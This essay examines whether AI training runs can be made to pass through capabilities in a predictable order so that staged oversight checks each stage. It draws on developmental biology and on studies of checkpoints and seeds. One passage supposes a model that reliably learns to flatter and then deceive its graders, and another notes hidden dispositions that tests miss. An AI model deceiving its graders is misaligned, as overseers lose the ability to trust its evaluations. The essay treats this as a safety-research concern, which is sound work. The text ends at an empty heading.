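# Can AI training be canalized so that models pass reliably through safe developmental stages?

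## What would it mean to canalize a training run?

In developmental biology, canalization is the tendency of a developmental process to follow the same course despite disturbances. Eggs of one species differ a little in their genes and surroundings, but most still grow into animals with the same organs in the same places. An AI model also develops its abilities and habits over a long training process. If these appeared in a known order, developers could have the right test ready before each one emerged. Whether anyone can make training that regular is an open question.

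### How training works

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). It does this with a neural network, whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights or more. The weights start with random values, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

Training corrects the weights in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token from the ones before it, and works out the loss, a number that is high when the predictions were bad. The usual loss for a language model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs about 0.7; a token at one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The program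 then computes the gradient, which tells for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, and in its simplest form one step is

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η ∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ stands for the weights after *t* steps, *B*ₜ for the batch, ∇*L* for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

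Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant, so developers train it further. They may train it on examples of good answers, using the same loss. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A training run is one complete training of a model from its starting weights.

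Chance enters a training run at several points, mainly in the starting weights and the order of the data. A computer generates these "random" choices with a formula, and the number that starts the formula, the random seed, determines all of them. Developers also save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, which provide snapshots of its development. *Dynamical systems of fate and form in development*, a paper about embryos, uses the word "trajectory" for the progression of a system's state through a space of possible states. Similarly, a training trajectory is the sequence of states that a model passes through in a run, described by either its weights or its measured behaviour.

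Measured behaviour includes both capabilities and dispositions, which are easy to confuse. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as finding a security flaw in a program. A disposition is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as reporting the flaw, refusing to look for it, or lying about having found it. Evidence that different training runs produce models with the same capabilities is no evidence that those models have the same dispositions.

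### Waddington's valleys

Conrad Hal Waddington, a British embryologist and geneticist, introduced the idea of canalization in 1942 to describe how embryos tend to reach one definite end result even when conditions vary a little along the way. In *Principles of Embryology*, Waddington (1956) wrote that development has a number of alternative paths, and that minor abnormalities, such as a slight loss of material, do not affect where a path leads. The paths are also well separated. Waddington gives the example of tissue that will turn into a leg or a wing but that an experimenter can hardly make into anything in between.

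He drew this as a landscape. A ball, which stands for part of the embryo, rolls down a slope with forking valleys. At each fork the ball goes one way or the other and so comes closer to being, say, muscle or nerve. If something knocks the ball partway up the side of its valley, the slope brings it back. *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* (Verd, Crombach and Jaeger, 2014) summarizes a trajectory as more canalized the wider and deeper its valley is. Waddington also drew ropes under the surface that pull it into shape, to show that genes form the valleys and that the valleys can change while the ball is still rolling.

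After a disturbance, the ball returns to its course. Waddington coined the word homeorhesis for this, to distinguish it from homeostasis, the return to a fixed state. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Homeorhesis* uses a thermostat as its example of homeostasis. When the room cools, the heating comes on and the temperature goes back to where it was. A homeorhetic system goes back to where it would have been by now without the disturbance. Gare (2017), in *Chreods, Homeorhesis and Biofields*, describes a stream that is diverted from its bed and rejoins the middle of the valley further down. A very large diversion may send it over a ridge into a different valley.

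Only homeorhesis would be useful in training. In a homeorhetic run, a batch of corrupted text or a hardware fault would delay the model, but a few thousand steps later it would be about where it would have been without the disturbance. A homeostatic run would undo its progress after every step, so the model would learn nothing.

Waddington's landscape is easily confused with one that machine-learning researchers already use. They imagine the loss as a surface over all possible weights, with gradient descent as a walk downhill. A valley in that surface shows that nearby weights predict the text worse, but not that other runs will end up in the same valley, and two models can reach equal loss yet behave differently. Researchers can't settle the matter by looking at the surface either, because, as Verd and colleagues point out, such a surface can be drawn directly only for a system of at most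 two variables. Waddington wrote that his own drawing "cannot be interpreted rigorously", in a passage reproduced in Edinburgh University Library's *Waddington's epigenetic landscape* (2012), and he kept it because he found some mental picture comforting, however vague. For training runs, too, the drawing can suggest what to measure but can't replace the measurements.

### A working definition

Canalization has no settled meaning in machine learning. As a working definition, a training trajectory is canalized for a named measurement and a named range of disturbances when runs that differ by those disturbances stay close on that measurement. Write *m*ᵣ(*t*) for the measurement on run *r* after *t* steps. Then for any two runs *r* and *s* that differ only by disturbances in the stated range,

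|*m*ᵣ(*t*) − *m*ₛ(*t*)| ≤ ε

throughout the stretch of training in question, where ε is a tolerance that the experimenter fixes in advance.

The definition requires a named measurement because a process can hold one quantity steady while another drifts. In a lecture in *The Development of Mind*, Waddington described newts whose developing eyes had been given a larger, faster-growing lens from another species. The lens grew more slowly than it normally would, and the eyecup, the future retina, grew faster. The finished eye was too big, but its proportions were about normal. Its development was canalized for the ratio of the parts but not for their size. Similarly, a set of training runs might produce models that score almost the same on arithmetic but differ in how often they tell the truth. The measurement must also be one that changes during training. Models that cannot do long division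 all score zero on it, but those identical scores are not evidence of canalization.

Lancaster University's entry on canalization distinguishes variation in the initial conditions from variation in the conditions encountered later in development. For a model, different starting weights belong to the first group, and a changed data order or a period of bad data belongs to the second. A training run that tolerates one kind of variation may not tolerate the other. In a 1962 passage that Gare quotes, Waddington spoke of a balance between inflexibility and flexibility and used the word canalization for a "limited responsiveness". A developer needs the same balance, because a run that resisted every influence would also resist training meant to make the model honest.

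"The same course" can mean that runs pass through their stages in the same order, that they arrive at the same end state, or that a run returns to its course after a disturbance. None of the three guarantees the others. Two runs might both learn to write code before they learn to plan long tasks and still end with different attitudes to instructions, or they might learn these skills in opposite orders and end up alike. Runs that differ only in their seeds may stay close because nothing disturbed them much, so comparing them is a weak test of recovery. To test recovery, an experimenter would copy a checkpoint, disturb one of the copies, train both on the same data, and see whether the gap between them shrinks. The tolerance then has to allow a stated time for the disturbed copy to catch up.

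A trajectory that meets the definition still needs an explanation. In the discussion after Waddington's lecture, another speaker, Longuet-Higgins, objected that naming a developmental process does not explain it. Waddington agreed, saying that the name only makes clearer what needs explaining. He thought natural selection had done much to stabilize development, but he also saw hints that complex interacting systems have some stability of their own. Training runs have no evolutionary history, so any canalization they show must come from the data, the architecture, the training method or some general property of learning.

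### Some hard cases

If a developer repeats a training run with the same seed, data and software, on hardware that does arithmetic in the same order, every checkpoint will be identical. This reproducibility is valuable for finding bugs, but it gives no evidence of canalization because nothing disturbed the run. A ball balanced on a ridge will also fall the same way twice if nothing changes. Identical twins are a rough counterpart in biology. The figure *Waddington's "Epigenetic Landscape"* shows two "runs" of development from one genotype, which have the same chances of a given trait but may still turn out differently.

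If training runs reach the same end state by different routes, only the end state is canalized. Waddington recounts an experiment by the psychologist Jerome Bruner in which babies could keep a moving picture in focus by sucking fast enough, but could not suck and look at the same time. All the babies got round the problem, but in different ways. One sucked in short bursts, while another sucked for much longer and presumably attended less. Judged only by the result, this is reliable, but a test designed for one strategy and given halfway through would have been wrong for most of the babies. Waddington insisted that students of development are interested in the final state and "also in the course by which it gets there", a line that Verd and colleagues quote. The course matters to anyone who plans to inspect a model during training, because a test designed for one route may not suit a model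 that takes another.

The last case is a harmful course that runs follow reliably. Suppose that under every seed and data order, a model learns to flatter its graders and then to deceive them. By the definition, this course is strongly canalized. The definition should not depend on whether a course is good or bad, because the same steep sides that protect a good course from accidents would protect a bad one from correction. Edinburgh University Library records a description of Waddington's valley paths, which he called chreodes, as the path of a homing missile. Even a harmful canalized course has some benefit, because developers can study a harm in small models and prepare for it if it appears at the same point in every run. A harm that appears in one run out of twenty may never show up in their tests.

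### Order and timing

A stage here means a stretch of training marked off by measurable changes in capabilities, dispositions or internal structure. Where one stage ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convenience, as Waddington admitted of stages in childhood. Whether stages must follow a fixed order matters more. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that a child's mental stages follow a definite sequence, while Bruner thought the sequence very flexible. Waddington thought that some things can't develop until others have, and that the task is to find out which. The same is true of models. If one skill is built out of another, their order should survive many disturbances, but an order that holds only because of the mix of training data may change when the mix does.

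Even if skills always emerge in the same order, their timing can vary between runs. A skill's emergence point is the first checkpoint at which a model passes a set score on that skill. Suppose three skills emerge at steps 10, 20 and 40 in one run, and at steps 20, 50 and 90 in another. The order is the same, so any rank correlation between the runs equals 1, but the skills emerge later in the second run by factors of 2, 2.5 and 2.25. Three skills have only six possible orders, so if all were equally likely, the two runs would agree by chance one time in six.

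Suppose the developers saw the slower run first and planned to have a safeguard against the third skill in place by step 80. In the faster run, the model would have had that skill for 40 steps before the safeguard was ready. A rule based on the order of the skills would work better. Under this rule, the developers would pause training when the second skill appears, finish the safeguard, and resume only once it works. The rule works in both runs, although it gives 20 steps of warning in the faster run and 40 in the slower one. How often the developers need to test the model also depends on timing. If they tested a checkpoint every 25 steps, they would find the first two skills of the faster run together at step 25 and couldn't tell which had appeared first.

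The slower run is still roughly a stretched copy of the faster one. Developers who knew the faster run and saw the first skill arrive at step 20 instead of 10 could double the remaining arrival times and predict the other two skills at steps 40 and 80. Both predictions would be ten steps too early. An example with three invented skills isn't evidence about real models, but it shows why "the same order" and "the same schedule" need separate evidence.

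### The proposal

None of this makes a model safe. For that, the proposal needs safe stages, meaning stages at which the available tests and safeguards are adequate for the model's current capabilities. Whether a stage is safe therefore depends on the people looking after the model as well as on the model itself. The same checkpoint may be at a safe stage in a laboratory that can contain it and measure its dispositions, but not in one that can't. A better test can make a stage safe without any change to the weights. A gain in capability can end a safe stage even if the model's dispositions stay the same, because a tendency that did little harm in a weak model may do great harm in a strong one.

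The full proposal is to train models so that capabilities and dispositions appear in a predictable order, to make each stage safe, and to check the model at each stage before the next one begins. Under this arrangement, known as staged oversight, training would continue past a set point only if the model passed the tests for that point. Developers would know which tests to prepare because the order is predictable. They would still need the checks however well established the order was, because a disturbance larger than any they had tried could push a run onto a different developmental path. The order would also have to hold between small and large models, as well as between seeds, because developers will mostly learn it from runs cheap enough to repeat and then rely on it in a run too expensive to do twice.

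## How do organisms keep their development on course?

If development follows valleys as Waddington pictured it, a large enough disturbance should push an embryo from one valley into another. Waddington tested this on fruit flies. When he exposed embryos to ether vapour, some grew a second thorax, the part of the body that carries the wings. He bred from those flies and repeated the process for about 20 generations, by which time some flies grew a second thorax without ether. In a similar experiment, published in 1953, he heated flies, and about 40 per cent of them grew wings that lacked a small cross-vein. After several generations of selective breeding, the vein was missing even in flies he had not heated.

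Waddington named this genetic assimilation. He thought the flies already carried different versions of many genes, and that development normally ran the same way whichever versions a fly had. Biologists call this cryptic variation, meaning genetic differences that have visible effects only when conditions change. The ether or heat made the differences visible, and breeding from the affected flies then brought together the versions that favoured the new form. The result looks like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, but Waddington did not think the treatment had given the flies a new heritable trait.

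Other geneticists pointed out that a simple threshold could produce the same results. Suppose that ten genes each add 0 or 1 to a fly's score, and that the vein goes missing at a score of 9 or more in normal conditions but at 6 or more after a heat shock. A fly that scores 7 then loses the vein only if it is heated. Breeding from the heated flies that lost the vein raises the scores of later generations, until some flies reach 9 and lose the vein at ordinary temperatures. On this account, the threshold hides the differences between flies that score from 0 to 8, and nothing steers a disturbed embryo back on course. Waddington thought this was a simplified version of his own view. His results fit both accounts, so by themselves they are weak evidence for valleys.

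### Hsp90 and its critics

In 1998 Rutherford and Lindquist proposed that a single protein, Hsp90, hides much of this variation. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes, including many that control development. Flies with a damaged Hsp90 gene grew abnormal wings, eyes and legs, and the abnormalities depended on the strain. Selective breeding preserved the abnormalities, which soon appeared even in flies without the damaged gene. Rutherford and Lindquist called Hsp90 a capacitor because it seemed to store genetic variation and release it under stress. Waddington's heat shock may have worked because heat damages many proteins at once, and these tie up Hsp90 that a developing embryo would otherwise use. *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich, 2016) recounts similar later results in plants and yeast.

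Hsp90 does not protect every trait, however. Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006), in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, compared two groups of 450 male flies with matching genetic backgrounds, one of which had a faulty copy of the Hsp90 gene. Flies almost always have four scutellar bristles, which grow on the back. In the control group, 8 flies had the wrong number, compared with 35 in the group with the faulty gene. The variation in wing size hardly changed. Hsp90 mostly affected counts that normally stay fixed. Milton and colleagues explain that the signal that makes a bristle can vary a lot without changing the count, but near a threshold a small further change adds or removes a bristle. They could not predict how much, or in which direction, a shortage of Hsp90 would change a particular fly.

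A more basic objection is that a burst of new variation after Hsp90 is blocked doesn't show that Hsp90 reduces the effects of mutations on average. Suppose that Hsp90 hides the effects of half of all new mutations, and that the other half have effects only while Hsp90 is working. Natural selection can remove harmful mutations whose effects show, but the hidden ones pile up. When a biologist later collects wild flies and blocks their Hsp90, the hidden mutations take effect and new variation appears, even though Hsp90 never reduced the effect of the average new mutation.

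To find out whether this had happened, Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, needed mutations that natural selection had barely affected, so they used 94 lines of yeast descended from one ancestor. Earlier researchers had restarted each line 100 times from a single colony, picked at random regardless of size so that slow-growing mutants had a fair chance of surviving. Over roughly 2,000 generations, each line had gathered about four single-letter mutations, plus more in repetitive stretches of DNA. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues grew every line with and without a drug that blocks Hsp90, photographed the cells, and reduced 132 measurements of their shape to 29 composite traits.

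If Hsp90 buffered new mutations, blocking it should have made the lines more different from one another. Instead, they became significantly more alike on 7 of the 29 traits and significantly more different on none. In four collections of yeast that had lived under natural selection, the same drug tended to increase the differences. The team also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two distant strains. These offspring carried old mutations in combinations that selection had never acted on, and they also became more alike. In every group, the drug changed which lines had large or small cells, for example, much more than it changed the overall spread.

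These results cover only cell shape in yeast, but the logic applies more widely. Losing a buffer releases hidden variation, but hidden variation can also appear when no general buffer has been lost. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues note that an earlier experiment deleting the gene for another suspected buffer led to the same conclusion, and they ask whether any single gene makes an organism robust to mutations across its whole genome. Schell and colleagues would call Hsp90 a global modifier instead of a buffer, meaning a gene that changes the effects of many others in any direction.

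Some biologists doubt that the variation existed before the shock. Genomes contain transposons, pieces of DNA that can move to new places and disrupt the genes where they land. Sato's 2018 review, *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms*, describes evidence that a shortage of Hsp90 in flies activates transposons and so causes new mutations. Fanti and colleagues repeated Waddington's experiments in 2017, sequenced the flies' DNA, and traced the new wing forms to small deletions and to transposons activated by the heat. If this is what usually happens, genetic assimilation has little to do with buffering, because the shock produces the mutations and selective breeding preserves them.

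Mobile DNA (transposons) is a poor explanation for a recent result in beetles. In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) reduced Hsp90 in male red flour beetles by interfering with its gene. Among the grandchildren, 32 of 757 had small eyes, which nobody had seen in that stock before. When the team fed beetles a drug that blocks Hsp90, 39 of 764 offspring had small eyes, and two repeats produced the same trait in just under 1 per cent of grandchildren. The trait persisted for generations without further treatment. When small-eyed beetles from the two methods were crossed, they had only small-eyed offspring, and sequencing pointed to the same short region of DNA in both lines, around a gene called *atonal* that helps to form eyes. Transposons would have had to land in nearly the same place each time, so a variant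 already hidden in the stock is a much simpler explanation.

The hidden variant was useful under constant light, where small-eyed pairs had 24.3 offspring on average, against 18.3 for their normal-eyed siblings. Under an ordinary cycle of day and night, there was no significant difference. Small eyes probably don't depend on DNA sequence alone, because drugs that alter the chemical marks on DNA's packaging brought back normal eyes in up to a third of offspring. Still, the beetles are good evidence that Hsp90 can hide a particular variant. They don't contradict the yeast result, since their stock came from a wild population long subject to natural selection, where Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues would expect hidden variants to have built up.

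### Networks that steady themselves

Development can also stay on course without a dedicated protector. One of the best-measured cases is the fruit fly embryo shortly before its cells start to fold into layers. The mother supplies a protein called Bicoid, which is most concentrated at the front of the egg and thins out towards the rear. Partly in response, a few genes, called gap genes, switch on in broad bands that prepare the body's segments. The Bicoid gradient differs between embryos, but the edge of the band for one gap gene, *hunchback*, varies in position by only about 1 per cent of the egg's length. If the edge formed wherever Bicoid fell to a fixed concentration, its position would vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 per cent.

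Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, traced the difference to the way gap genes regulate one another. They fitted a mathematical model of four gap genes to measurements from embryos and ran it with the Bicoid gradients of 88 individuals. The position of the *hunchback* edge varied by 1.3 per cent, and by 4.3 per cent when they stopped the other gap genes from influencing *hunchback*. In the model, extra Bicoid pushes the edge towards the rear, where two other gap genes, *Krüppel* and *knirps*, repress *hunchback* more strongly and limit the shift.

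Results from real embryos supported this. In embryos without *Krüppel* and *knirps*, the *hunchback* edge varied by 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent in normal embryos of the same age. Removing only one of the two genes did not have this effect, so experiments that removed one gene at a time would not have revealed it. Surkova and colleagues concede that their method exaggerated the variation in Bicoid, which was nearer 2 per cent when measured in live embryos. The true reduction may therefore be closer to twofold than to fourfold. The repression that reduces the variation also forms the bands, so the embryo needs no separate buffering mechanism. Suitable wiring is not enough, though, because only 15 of 23 fitted models with almost identical wiring kept the variation low.

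The group's companion paper, *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* (2009), explains the steadiness through attractors. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from any starting point in a surrounding region called its basin. In the front part of the modelled embryo, each nucleus comes close to a fixed end state before the folding starts, and initial differences in the level of each protein shrink about twentyfold. Further back, the nuclei are still far from any end state when the folding starts, but their trajectories have converged on a single curve and the differences have shrunk about tenfold. This convergence is what Waddington called homeorhesis, the return of a system to a path of change rather than to a fixed state.

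The protection works only within the basin. In one nucleus near the front of the modeled region, the level of Hunchback protein inherited from the mother is 53.6 on the model's scale. If it were below 52.1, the nucleus would reach a different end state.

Like Bruner's babies, the real embryos reached a reliable result by different routes. Early on, the bands of gene activity appeared at different times and even in different orders from one embryo to another, but the patterns converged later.

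### Robustness as a by-product

How might networks like this arise? Waddington's usual answer was that natural selection favours one best form and so rewards whatever keeps embryos close to it. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, tested whether selection for a best form is necessary. They simulated organisms that each consisted of ten genes regulating one another. The activity of gene *i* at the next step is

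*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*) ), with *f*(*x*) = 2/(1 + e^(−*ax*)) − 1

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, positive if it activates and negative if it represses. The function *f* squeezes the total into the range from −1 (fully off) to 1 (fully on), and *a* sets how abruptly a gene switches. A simple recurrent neural network has the same form. Here, however, the weights *w* are the organism's genes and stay fixed while it develops. Development consists of repeating the equation until the activities settle, and the settled pattern is the adult form. A network that has not settled within 100 steps dies.

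Each population had 500 individuals, which mated and mutated for 400 generations. To measure robustness, Siegal and Bergman replaced one weight at a time with a random number and recorded how much the adult form changed. Under strong selection for a particular form, mutations soon had much less effect. The same happened under weaker selection. It also happened, on about the same timescale, when no form was favored and the network only had to settle. In that case, the adult forms drifted from generation to generation while becoming more robust to mutation.

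Robustness may evolve because parents with fragile networks lose more offspring. Siegal and Bergman removed that disadvantage by letting every pair keep trying until it produced an offspring that settled, and robustness still evolved. Networks with more connections became more robust than sparse ones. The simulation still involved selection, however, because it always discarded networks that failed to settle. Siegal and Bergman admit that it is hard to think of a case in nature where development must be stable but its result doesn't matter. They argue that selection for stability operates even where selection also favours a particular form, and may act faster.

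In a follow-up the next year, the same pair deleted single genes from simulated networks. Populations descended from the damaged networks varied much more, as *Channelling Evolution* (Niven, 2004) describes. Yeast with deleted genes also showed more variable gene activity. Hsp90 may therefore be one of many genes whose loss exposes hidden differences. The warning from the 2016 yeast study, which Siegal co-authored, also applies here: the extra variation does not by itself show that the missing gene was a buffer.

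Canalization has another meaning in some work on artificial evolution. In *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) use it to describe a genome that makes some kinds of change likely and others rare. They give the example of human legs, which vary a lot in length between people but nearly always match in one person. They studied Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose the pictures they like and a program mates and mutates the small networks that encode them. Over many generations, the genomes became more likely to change in the ways their ancestors often had, so that one mutation might alter a whole part of a picture coherently.

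This is one way to get the balance that Waddington wanted, since it blocks some changes and leaves others open, but it does not stabilize the course of development. Huizinga and colleagues report that simulations rarely produce this sort of canalization, and they suspect that Picbreeder did because it has no overall goal. Their evidence for that is thin, and they themselves describe a model of insects by Kouvaris and colleagues that had goals, yet whole wings or antennae came to appear and disappear as units. The goals in that model kept changing, so the obstacle in other simulations may be a single fixed goal.

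### What carries over to training

Buffering in organisms is specific to a trait, as the bristles and wings show, and often to a disturbance too. Sato describes experiments by Hughes and colleagues on a row of skin cells in a nematode worm. Silencing one chaperone gene made the number of cells more variable only in warm conditions, while silencing another did so without heat. *Mouse Skull Mean Shape and Shape Robustness Rely on Different Genetic Architectures* reports that, in mice, mostly different genes limit the differences between individuals and those between the left and right sides of one skull. Some buffers are less specific, such as Hsp90, which protected bristle counts against both genetic and environmental variation in Milton and colleagues' flies. Still, these cases support the working definition's requirement to name both the measurement and the range of disturbances.

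Pass-or-fail tests can also mislead because, like bristle counts, they turn a continuous tendency into discrete results. Ten models may all pass while some score just above the threshold, and a slight change in conditions could then make several fail at once. Developers who also record the underlying scores would see how close each model is to failing.

Because steadiness can arise without anyone designing it, training runs might already be canalized in some respects. The most likely source is interactions between the parts of a model as it learns, as with the gap genes. But models of the gap gene network with nearly the same wiring differed in how well they damped disturbances, so an AI architecture can't be presumed stable from its diagram alone. Developers also abandon training recipes that fail to converge, which resembles the one filter that Siegal and Bergman kept. Whether that filter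 makes the surviving recipes more robust is an open question. As in organisms, hidden differences also persist among AI models, because discarding every model that visibly misbehaves leaves differences that the tests cannot detect. These may matter once conditions change.

The evolutionary history that produced this buffering has no equivalent in AI training. Fly development has been under natural selection for an enormous number of generations, in real weather and with real mutations. Even the small simulation by Siegal and Bergman put about 200,000 networks through development in each run of 400 generations. Developers refine a training recipe for the largest models over a few full-scale runs. Small models allow far more repetition, so developers could use them to select recipes for steadiness, but would then have to show that the steadiness persists in a larger model. Natural selection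 also favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, but nothing comparable favours honesty or restraint in a model unless developers measure those dispositions and choose their recipes accordingly.

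## Do language models acquire capabilities in the same order?

Different language models have so far acquired simple skills in much the same order, though at different times. This order is the easiest possible sign of canalization to check, because several developers have published checkpoints from whole training runs and anyone can test them. However, the evidence comes from small and medium-sized models doing short exercises, and some of the agreement may come from how researchers measure it.

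### The implicit curriculum

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string of letters, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or doing a small sum. Another 38 tasks were composite, most of which chained simple operations together. One was to turn "run" into "RUNNING", and another was to turn the Spanish "hola" into "olleh", which is "hello" backwards.

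Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or the first 300 billion for the Pythia family, whose runs end there. They counted a skill as having emerged when a model scored at least 80 per cent on it. Models generally learned first to copy and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. They then learned to capitalize letters, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge, and finally to do a long tail of harder and composite tasks. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because nobody had arranged the training data to teach the skills in that order.

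To compare two models, they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across the 45 pairs of models, it ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. The models Amber and Crystal come from the same developers, but Amber learned mostly from ordinary text and Crystal from a mixture with much more computer code. Their correlation was .87, so the order remained similar despite a considerable change in the data.

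The order was less consistent across model sizes. The OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights had a correlation of .93, but the one with 1 billion weights had a correlation of only .72 with the largest. The lowest correlation, .64, was between the largest and smallest models in the study. This is a problem for the proposal, which needs the order to hold between small and large models.

Liu and colleagues also expected each composite task to emerge no earlier than its components. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19 the composite came before one of its components, and in 3 it came before both. If a composite and two components emerged in random order, the composite would come last a third of the time, so 54 is well above chance. But a composite also meets the expectation if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its components, which is likely with so few checkpoints, or if the model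 never learns it. Most composites that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

The three complete reversals all involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions used single words, so the composites may just have been easier. Even when a composite task seems certain to depend on a simpler one, the wording of the test can make the composite appear to be learned first.

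### How much of the agreement is about order?

The correlations depend heavily on the definition of emergence. The mean correlation was .86 with a fixed pass mark of 50 per cent instead of 80. Liu and colleagues also tried relative pass marks, which count a task as emerged when the model first reaches a set fraction of its own best score. The mean correlation fell to .53 at half of the best score and .50 at 80 per cent, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement.

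Their explanation is that relative marks are misleading for weak models. If a model never gets more than 10 per cent on a task, it passes the halfway mark at 5 per cent, which may be luck. That seems right, and a fixed mark is more useful to a developer who needs a safeguard, because the developer cares about what the model can do. However, the drop may have a second cause. Under a fixed mark, all the tasks that a model never learns share the last rank, which can produce a high correlation by itself.

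Some of the 0.81 correlation probably reflects which tasks the models learned at all, rather than the order in which they learned them. Suppose two models are given ten tasks, and both learn the same five, but in exactly opposite orders. The five failed tasks tie for ranks 6 to 10, so each gets the average rank, 8. The rank correlation is still 0.72, because the models agree about which tasks they failed. Nothing suggests that the real models were this extreme, but a correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would measure how far they agree about order.

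The tasks are another limit. They have short, unambiguous answers, and the team chose them so that a model with a billion weights could eventually do most of them. They include nothing like planning a long project or finding a security flaw, and none measures a disposition.

### Predicting one skill's curve from the others

Liu and colleagues also looked for the order inside the models. For each task, they gave a model prompts with a few worked examples, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged its internal activity at the point where it was about to answer. The result is a list of numbers called a function vector, which roughly identifies the computation the model uses for that task. They then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the others:

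*â*(*t*) = Σⱼ βⱼ *a*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the model's score on task *j* at step *t*, and βⱼ is a weight that the method calculates from how similar the tasks' function vectors are. The weights stay the same throughout training. If tasks with similar vectors are learned at similar times, the weighted sum should follow the hidden curve.

The predicted curves often matched the actual ones, with a squared correlation that averaged between .68 and .84, depending on the model. For translating French into English and capitalizing the result, the squared correlation was .99 in one 7-billion-weight model, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. For the same task from English into French, it was only .51, with an average error of about 7 points.

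A squared correlation can be high even when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. When the team predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, the average error for the largest model rose from 10 points to 24, yet the squared correlation went up slightly. So the simple tasks predicted fairly well when the model would improve at a composite task, but not how good it would be.

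These predictions cannot be made in advance, because the predicted score at step *t* uses the other tasks' scores at the same step. The function vector also requires correct answers, so the model must be able to do the task at some checkpoint before anyone can compute the vector. A developer could use the method to fill in a curve that nobody measured, but not to get advance warning of a new skill.

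### Fifty runs from five recipes

Comparing one run each of ten models does not show what a second run of the same model would do. To study this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, in *PolyPythias*. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens and produced 154 checkpoints.

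Average scores on multiple-choice tests followed similar curves across seeds. The team also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal activity. The probes' scores rose at about the same stage in models of every size, and the curves for different sizes correlated at .99 on average. Any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the high correlation is only limited evidence that the models developed alike.

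Individual answers agreed much less. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Between runs of the same size, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that the two models give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak is an artefact, because untrained models may all start by picking the same wrong answers. By the working definition, these runs were canalized for their average scores but not for their answers.

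One result concerns gender bias, which is closer to a disposition than a skill. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement, and at about the same time they shifted sharply towards words for men where either gender would have fitted. But results on gender bias tests varied a lot between seeds. The team attributes most of that variation to poor tests, so we can't tell from these runs whether such a bias develops as regularly as a skill.

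Van der Wal and colleagues looked for phases in the weights themselves by fitting a hidden Markov model. This statistical model assumes that a system is always in one of a few unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. The measurements were summaries of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, and included no test scores. They used five states for every size of model so that they could compare sizes, so the number five is partly a choice, and the method would divide even a smooth process into states. More importantly, 48 of the 50 runs went through their states in a straight line, without going back.

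The other two runs, both with 410 million weights, entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth, jumped to the fifth, and later fell back to the first. Their loss spiked, and their test scores dropped suddenly and ended well below those of the other eight runs of that size. Their weights had left the usual path long before their scores fell, which suggests that developers could watch for such departures. However, the team could not reliably forecast final scores from the early part of a run.

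Two of the fifty runs went bad, and both were among the ten at the largest model size. Ten runs are too few to show that instability grows with size, but a developer who had studied only the four smaller sizes would have had no warning of it. Neither run recovered by the end of training, so whatever went wrong was too large for training to correct.

Averages can also hide skills that a model acquires with some random seeds but not others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues made 80 copies of a trained model with half a billion weights, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. The copies' scores split into two groups. Some were near zero because the copies had not relearned the required answer format, and the rest were at least 25 per cent,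 the level expected from guessing. The training loss showed no such split. Every copy of a model three times the size relearned the format. Depending on the seed, a developer who trained the smaller model once could have concluded that the skill appears at this stage or that it doesn't appear at all.

### From single words to phrases

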